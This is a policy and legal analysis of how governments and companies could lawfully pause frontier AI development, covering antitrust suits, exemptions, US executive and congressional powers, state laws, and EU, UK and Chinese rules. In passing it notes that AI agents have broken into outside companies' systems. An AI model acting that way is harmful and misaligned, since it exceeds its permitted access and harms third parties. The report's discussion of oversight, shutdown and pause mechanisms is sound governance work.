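Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI before any pause existed. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California.

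The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and that the agreement mostly took shape in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei. They cite the July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, as evidence of earlier coordination because it acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They say subscribers will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

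The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies agreeing among themselves. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, also argues that people could lose control of AI if "private self-serving agreements" between profit-making companies determine how safe it is.

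The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, which is difficult because the executives' replies of 12 September contained no date, limit or promise to stop. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", is weak evidence of an agreement. A court can still infer one from conduct and communications, and the internal messages that the plaintiffs may obtain if the case proceeds could matter more than the public posts. The plaintiffs must also show a loss, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models. Press coverage dates from the days around the filing and reports no answer from the companies, no decision on whether the four plaintiffs may represent other subscribers, and no ruling on the claims.

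Even if the case fails, company lawyers now know that executives' public agreement with a competitor's essay can lead to a lawsuit within a week. They may advise against the detailed talks that a pause would need, especially since private plaintiffs can bring a class action regardless of the government's view.

### Asking the government together

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, competitors may lobby together, even for laws that would limit competition between them. In the earlier case, decided in 1961, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a joint attempt to influence legislation, whatever the railroads' motive. The doctrine does not cover sham petitions, where companies use the petitioning process itself to harm a rival and do not care about the outcome.

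The July statement seems well within the protection, since its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort. A joint request for a statute ordering every frontier developer to pause would seem to be protected too. The companies could even draft the bill together.

The protection ends when the companies carry out the restraint themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal *per se*. The lawyers were free to ask for higher fees, but not to withhold their services together to get them. AI companies that jointly stopped training to push Congress to act would be in much the same position.

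### How a government can permit a pause

Governments have several ways to reduce the legal risk. They differ most in whether they bind anyone other than the agency that grants them.

| Option | Who grants it | Likely speed | Effect on private and state suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Months | Does not stop them |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Months | Does not stop them |
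| Advisory opinion | FTC or its staff | Months | Does not stop them |
| Section 708 agreement | President or a delegated official, with the attorney general's approval | Months | Gives a defence under federal and state antitrust law |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) | Already law; companies file a notice | Weeks for joint research; a pause would need an amendment | Does not stop them, but can limit damages to actual losses |
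| Statutory exemption | Congress | Slow unless Congress treats it as an emergency | Stops them if the text also covers state law |
| Mandate | Congress, or an agency that already has the power | Slow if it needs a new statute | Stops antitrust claims over the conduct it requires |

#### What the agencies can do alone

The Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. By mid-2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. The old guidelines would have helped little with a pause. One "safety zone" covered collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research where at least three independent efforts could substitute for the joint one. A pause that included nearly every frontier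 developer would fail both tests. The agencies could use new guidelines to state when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but courts would not have to follow the guidelines.

To get a business review letter, companies describe a specific proposal to the department, which replies that it does not currently plan to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention. Felstead suggests that AI laboratories may not have applied because they feared the department would decline to say, leaving them with no reassurance after they had drawn attention to their plan.

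The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly. When the Commission issues an opinion itself, it will not proceed against a company that disclosed all the relevant facts and relied on the advice in good faith, as long as the company stops promptly if the Commission withdraws its approval. An opinion from FTC staff offers less protection because it does not bind the Commission.

These tools may be enough for talks about tests, incidents and common definitions. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But for a pause, the agencies can promise only that they won't take action themselves. A company with a favourable letter could still face a class action like the one in California, or a suit by a state attorney general who disagrees with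 the federal agencies.

#### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the president or a delegate bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the purpose. Government representatives supervise the companies' meetings. Participants gain a defence against federal and state antitrust suits for what they do within the agreement.

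The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. Its agreement took effect in August 2020, about five months after the president declared a national emergency. A pause on AI would be a much less natural use of the section, because it would hold production back, while the pandemic agreement aimed to get more goods to hospitals. The government would have to show that uncontrolled AI development may threaten national defence, which under the Act includes protecting critical infrastructure. That argument is plausible now that AI agents have broken into outside companies' systems, though a plaintiff could ask a court to reject it.

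Section 708 is probably the best existing tool for an agreed pause, because it covers state and private claims and needs no new law, but the president must be willing to use it. In September, Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, so this option may have to wait until he changes his mind or leaves office.

#### Changing the law

The NCRPA protects joint research ventures. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the agencies faces only actual damages, so the $360 million in the example above would fall to $120 million. The Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of the participants' products, and it generally excludes restrictions on their research outside the venture. A pause involves both kinds of restriction. Felstead proposes a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to a demonstrated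 risk and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The change would be modest, since a court applying the rule of reason could still find such a pause unlawful.

A full exemption would go further. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill modeled on it, which would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance" meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the proposal, but the bill's wording suits warnings and joint investigations better than a pause. Judges would have to decide whether a company that stops training is giving "assistance" to its rivals, so companies should not rely on the bill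 to make a pause lawful.

An antitrust exemption for pauses should explicitly state that purpose. It should identify the work that may stop and the companies that may take part, override state antitrust law, and end on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. It should not protect the companies if they discuss prices, customers or wages, because they do not need to agree on these to stop a training run. An exemption is too broad if a company could use it to delay a product for commercial reasons, which would be possible if the companies alone decided what counts as a safety risk.

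A mandate, such as the bills before Congress that would let regulators block dangerous models, avoids most of these drafting problems. The companies need no agreement because each obeys the same order. They should still be careful about voluntary additions. If the law required a three-month pause and the companies privately agreed to extend it to six, the last three months would result from their own agreement rather than the law.

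### The dispute over an exemption

In September, Amodei wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without one. The industry appears to have since sought something wider. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Permission to talk and permission to slow down carry very different risks for the public, so an official who receives such a request should first establish which one the companies want.

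"Moat-digging" is the administration's charge that the companies want lasting protection from competitors. The charge has some substance, because during a pause the leading companies could keep selling their current models without worrying that a rival would soon release a better one. They would then have less reason to cut prices. This is less of a concern if companies outside the agreement can catch up, but a pause that lets them do so may achieve little for safety.

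David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Either company could do so alone without an antitrust exemption, but a company that would stop only if its rivals did would need an agreement with them, which could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the companies' sincerity, since they ask Washington for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. His scepticism carries particular weight because the FTC is one of the two agencies that could issue guidance. The two requests are compatible if legislation takes years and the companies need legal protection in the meantime. If that is their reason, they should accept an exemption that expires when the regulation takes effect, so offering one would be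 a reasonable test of their sincerity.

Opposition also comes from lawmakers and campaigners against monopoly. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history such an exemption, as Huamani reports. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but they offer a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington provides what they regard as real leadership.

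Antitrust specialists are nearly as wary of an exemption but more open to guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance, including business review letters and FTC advisory opinions. Several thought the rule of reason could already separate genuine safety work from collusion, and one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, because they would then have to consider every other social goal too. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the report is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

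The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Their preference for guidance makes sense for cooperation that courts would probably uphold anyway, but it is less convincing for a pause with binding commitments and penalties, because guidance cannot bind a private plaintiff or a judge who reads *NCAA* strictly. One of the experts who most firmly opposed an exemption wanted the government to regulate frontier models before release instead, which is the more consistent position for a pause of any length. If the government believes the danger is great enough to suspend competition, it can order the pause itself and take responsibility for the terms.

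### European and British law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in other countries where they sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in making exhaust-cleaning systems better than the law required. The companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers.

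EU law has a written defence for agreements that restrict competition. Such an agreement is valid if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies normally judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and risk a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong. If every leading developer joined, a pause would struggle to meet at least the last condition. EU courts have sometimes also accepted restraints that serve a legitimate public aim, which may leave more room for a pause than *Professional Engineers* does. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out that justification for agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a court may well put a pause in that category.

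British law closely follows the European wording, but the Competition Act 1998 also gives ministers a power that neither American agency has. They can issue an order excluding an agreement from the ban on anticompetitive agreements if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The government used this power in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic, and the orders took only days to prepare. A minister could do the same for an AI pause, and private claims under that ban would also fail. The order would have no force in an American court, where the California subscribers could still sue.

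## Ordering a pause: which bodies have the power

A government order avoids the antitrust problem, but the body issuing it needs the legal power to do so. No US agency has clear authority to make every frontier developer stop training, and the president's emergency powers are poorly suited to the task. Congress could create that authority, and its members had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December 2026.

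Most existing powers apply when a developer releases a model to customers. Fewer cover a developer's internal use of its own models, and fewer still cover training, so most would leave recursive self-improvement largely unrestricted.

### What the US executive can do now

#### The executive order of 2 June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a government review of the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order gave agencies 60 days to design this process.

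Taking part is voluntary, and the government gains no right to refuse a release. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous because it could automate AI research would not qualify on that ground.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, according to the accounting firm EY's alert *Executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"* (2026). O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May over concern that the text could weaken the American lead in AI. After Trump signed the later version, the White House said that it was not overseeing all new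 models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". A company challenging a compulsory pause could quote that statement against the government.

A voluntary review can still put pressure on a developer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. OpenAI postponed the general launch of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns, which suggests that such pressure can work. It works quickly, but only if the company is willing to cooperate.

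#### Export controls

Section 3(c) limits officials' powers under the order but not under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule.

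The directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail (The Diplomatic Insight, 2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply.

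No other federal power has stopped the use of a frontier model so fast. It also applied to the company's own foreign employees. If the department sent a similar letter about a model still in training, the developer would have to take its foreign researchers off the project, which could slow the work considerably. But American citizens could continue, so the letter would not amount to a pause. The method may become less effective with repeated use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the directive, advises companies to consider controls that identify users' nationality. A developer with such controls could cut off foreign users and keep serving everyone else.

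#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate transactions. The emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A president could invoke the Act within days to stop a developer from selling access to a Chinese company, or to block a foreign investment. The Act would be much harder to use against an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas. The government could cite foreign shareholders and the risk of foreign theft, but it would be stretching a sanctions law to cover domestic research.

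Courts have limited the Act twice in ways that bear on AI. In 2020 two federal courts blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the Act does not let the president regulate the exchange of "informational materials". In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act's power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. Courts would probably be similarly sceptical of a president who claimed that the Act allowed a ban on training.

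#### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect a voluntary agreement. Other parts of the Act let the government compel companies, though Congress has to renew them periodically. Title I lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could use these powers to reserve data-centre capacity for defensive cybersecurity, which would leave less compute for training and slow a developer without forbidding it to train. The president can control the distribution of a material across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence. AI chips might meet that test, but the government would struggle to explain how leaving them idle serves the purpose of the Act.

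The Act is better suited to finding out what companies are doing. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on it to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order, but a new president could restore it in weeks. Officials would then know which training runs a later order had to cover, although the reporting requirement itself would not stop any training.

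#### Procurement

EY expects that compulsory review before release would need an act of Congress, except for companies that sell to the government. A federal agency can make almost anything a condition of a new contract, including a promise not to train above a certain size, so in principle it could restrict training and internal use as well as release. But a developer can decline the contract, and the developer with the most to gain from racing has the most reason to decline. Courts also limit how far a president can use contracts to make general policy. Several federal courts blocked Biden's 2021 requirement that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19, finding that a law about efficient purchasing did not authorize a public health measure.

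### Could Washington order a pause today?

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, argues that Washington could already require American companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". This is plausible administratively, because there are only a few companies, their largest data centres are hard to hide, and the simplest version of the proposal would only require them to use all their compute to serve customers. The government as a whole also has the legal power, because Congress has broad authority over interstate commerce and could pass a short statute. The claim is much less convincing for a president acting alone, as one would probably have to in a crisis. Companies could challenge a presidential order on five main grounds.

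**Lack of authority from Congress** is the most dangerous legal objection for the government. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* because no statute allowed the seizure. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court added that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of vast economic and political significance. Halting training at some of the world's most valuable companies would surely be such a decision. The government could reply that courts usually defer to the president on national security, and that AI agents have already broken into outside systems. That argument would help most with a brief order that targets a specific danger and is based on a statute that at least mentions the relevant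 technology, and least with an open-ended ban on training.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would apply if an agency ordered the pause. Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, which takes months. They can skip this step for "good cause", such as an emergency, but they must still give reasons supported by the evidence. An agency that reverses its policy must also acknowledge the change, which would be awkward for an administration that rejected a slowdown in September 2026. In 2010 a federal judge blocked a moratorium on offshore drilling within weeks because the government had not justified its breadth.

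The Administrative Procedure Act limits some government powers more than others. It does not cover the president directly, and Congress exempted export controls from most of it. Rules under the Defense Production Act have a separate, faster comment procedure, which officials can waive in urgent cases. Courts therefore have the least room to review the powers that the government can use fastest, though a company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

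A company might also argue that a pause violates its freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Developers could extend that reasoning to models, whose output is largely text. But a limit on training compute applies regardless of a model's intended output, and courts review such content-neutral rules less strictly. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, because the law served important national security interests unrelated to suppressing speech. A ban on publishing research would be far harder to defend than a ban on training runs, since it would restrict speech directly and in advance. An order for a pause should therefore not restrict publication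 unless a paper would itself create a serious danger.

The property argument is weaker still. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and idle chips lose value quickly. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is a closer precedent. In 1942 the War Production Board had ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more urgent work, and the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. AI companies that could still sell access to their existing models would have a weaker claim than the mine owners, who had to stop production altogether. Even if the companies won, the usual remedy would be money, so the pause could continue.

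The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually means a hearing before the government takes away a right. An emergency can justify holding the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once, because it offered the owners a prompt hearing later. An AI statute could likewise let officials order an immediate pause and give the companies a prompt hearing afterwards.

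The objections about agency procedure, free speech and due process affect how the government should write and justify a pause order. Even a well-written order could fail if the body issuing it lacks the authority to do so, and only Congress can reliably grant that authority. The preparation that Lifland and colleagues call optional should therefore include passing a statute that grants it before a pause is needed.

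### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering three main bills, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who tests the models and how far the government could intervene inside a company.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
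|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| **Testers** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Trigger** | A model that the government considers dangerous | A developer's plan to release an advanced model | A planned internal or external deployment, or a serious and immediate danger |
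| **Power to block** | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency halt orders |
| **Internal models** | Developer's own safety framework must cover internal use (July text) | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal use; possible limits on growth in capabilities |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
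| **Status on 4 December 2026** | Introduced in July; revised version outlined in November | Announced for introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mainly on companies' own safety frameworks. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also face assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

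Two details of that text would make it a poor basis for a pause. First, it treats a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks, so a developer could defend a very dangerous model by promising very large benefits. Second, it lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less compute, the regulator could not extend the law to cover them.

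The first deadlines are also long. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and existing developers would have a year to publish theirs. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version.

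#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's office announced the bill on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system under which developers could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, in which companies nominally volunteer for review. Licensing gives the government strong control over release because it can keep a model off the market by delaying approval, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. But a developer that never seeks approval can keep using the model in its own laboratory unless the law separately forbids that.

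#### The SAFE AI Act

The third bill comes closest to authorising a pause. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, presumably including compute, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

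It is less certain that CAISI could set the permitted growth at zero. A company would argue that a power to limit a rate implies that some growth will continue, and the Supreme Court's demand for clear authorisation would support that argument. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding that the limits may include a complete halt for a stated time.

The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost as soon as it passed. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes them as "targeted" and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording suits a response to one dangerous model better than an industry-wide pause, which would mostly affect models that had shown no sign of such danger. The broader powers would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became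 law at the end of January 2027, CAISI could not limit the growth of capabilities until the end of July 2028.

#### Prospects

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. Trump could still veto it, and an override needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The SAFE AI Act's single Republican sponsor helps, but an override would need many more Republicans.

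Lawmakers have also proposed narrower powers. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to build a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu argued that the Commerce Department had been forced to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models. Its announcement focuses on deployed models that go wrong, so the bill would fill a gap in emergency response without giving anyone control over training.

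As of December, the three main bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, unlike earlier proposals. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, Senate negotiators were still planning to override state AI laws, in a draft that would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the final law leaves stronger state laws in place, a state could order a pause even if federal regulators chose not to.

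### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none lets an official order a pause. The laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to stop a developer's work, even if a summary describes an alarming risk.

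New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators first approved a stronger version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

California retreated in a similar way. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and barred them from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which followed a year later, focused on transparency. The lack of a power to pause is therefore a political choice, made when lawmakers worried more about driving companies away than about AI systems improving themselves.

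Newsom has since moved towards stronger controls. A report he commissioned, published on 18 November 2026, recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Hashim and colleagues reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. They consider the states the best hope for fast action. California has leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

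But a Californian pause would face its own legal challenges. Companies would argue that the state was regulating research and data centres in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. That ruling helps California, but it concerned goods sold in the state, whereas a pause would cap research. Congress could also pass a law to override the cap, and the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

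### The European Union

On paper, the European Commission has more power over released models than any American agency. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

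The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including by accessing the source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue with the company, and it can accept binding commitments instead. The Act sets no deadline for these steps, and a contested case would probably take months.

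Most of these powers don't extend to training runs, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company could train a model in Europe, or anywhere else, without giving the Commission grounds to stop it. The Act is less clear about internal use. Its preamble suggests that a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product it sells. A coding model that helps build the company's next product might qualify, but the preamble is only a guide to interpretation.

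Articles 55 and 2(8) of the Act are also in some tension. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks that arise from "development" as well as from use, so the Commission could argue that a developer with a model already on sale must control the dangers of building its successor. The company would answer that Article 2(8) expressly exempts that work. Until a court decides, officials should assume that they can keep a model from reaching Europeans but can't stop a company from making it.

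In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, and give the Commission more responsibility for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. It would not expand the power to restrict or recall models to cover training, so a European pause on development would need a further change in the law.

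### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot block them. In a severe emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations prohibiting specified activities. They must show that the emergency threatens serious damage and that existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days, and expire after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. In principle, the regulations could cover training at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. But the Act does not extend to the company's data centres abroad, and a general fear of future AI systems would probably not count as an emergency.

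China's formal rules have a gap similar to Europe's. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public but exclude research that a company does not offer to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and regulators can suspend services that break the rules.

Informal instructions give the Chinese authorities much more control. In September 2025 the country's internet regulator told major technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's AI chips, the *Financial Times* reported, which affected the supply of compute for training. The authorities could order companies to stop training in the same way, probably within days, and a company would have little chance of overturning the order in court. China's participation in a pause would therefore depend less on its legal powers than on its willingness to join and on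 whether foreign governments could confirm an order that it might never publish.

### The powers compared

The speeds in the table are estimates of how long a first order would take, without counting any court challenge.

| Body | Power | Likely speed | Reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and NSA | Voluntary review under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days for each model | Release, with the developer's consent | Cannot refuse a release |
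| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Hours or days | Foreign users and foreign employees | American citizens can keep training and using the model |
| US president | Emergency economic powers | Days | Transactions with a foreign interest | Poor fit for domestic training |
| US president | Defense Production Act, compulsory parts | Weeks | Compute and information about training | Designed to direct production, not halt it |
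| US agencies as buyers | Contract conditions | Weeks or months | Whatever the contractor accepts, including training | A developer can decline the contract |
| US Congress | New statute | Months, or longer after a veto | Release, internal use and training | Has not passed one |
| California and New York | Transparency laws | Reports within hours or days of an incident | Frameworks and incidents; in California, also internal risks | No power to order a halt |
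| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act | Months | Models on the EU market | Excludes research before market placement |
| UK ministers | Emergency regulations | Days, for 30 days at a time | Potentially all work in the UK | Needs a serious emergency |
| Chinese authorities | Suspension of services; informal instructions | Days | Public services by law; training by instruction | No plan to slow down, and orders may be secret |

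## Three earlier standstills in the United States

American officials have backed halts to risky work before without a new act of Congress. In 1974 biologists voluntarily deferred some experiments with recombinant DNA, and the government later turned those voluntary limits into rules. In 2014 the government stopped paying for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The 2010 halt to deepwater oil drilling, the only one of the three aimed at private industry, was challenged in court within two weeks.

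### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 researchers could put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines, where it would multiply. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes for a toxin, cancer or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. Participants at a scientific conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already held back from one such experiment after a colleague objected.

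Berg's committee replied in July 1974 with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, David Baltimore and nine other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They asked only for careful thought before anyone joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and the rest of molecular biology carried on. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

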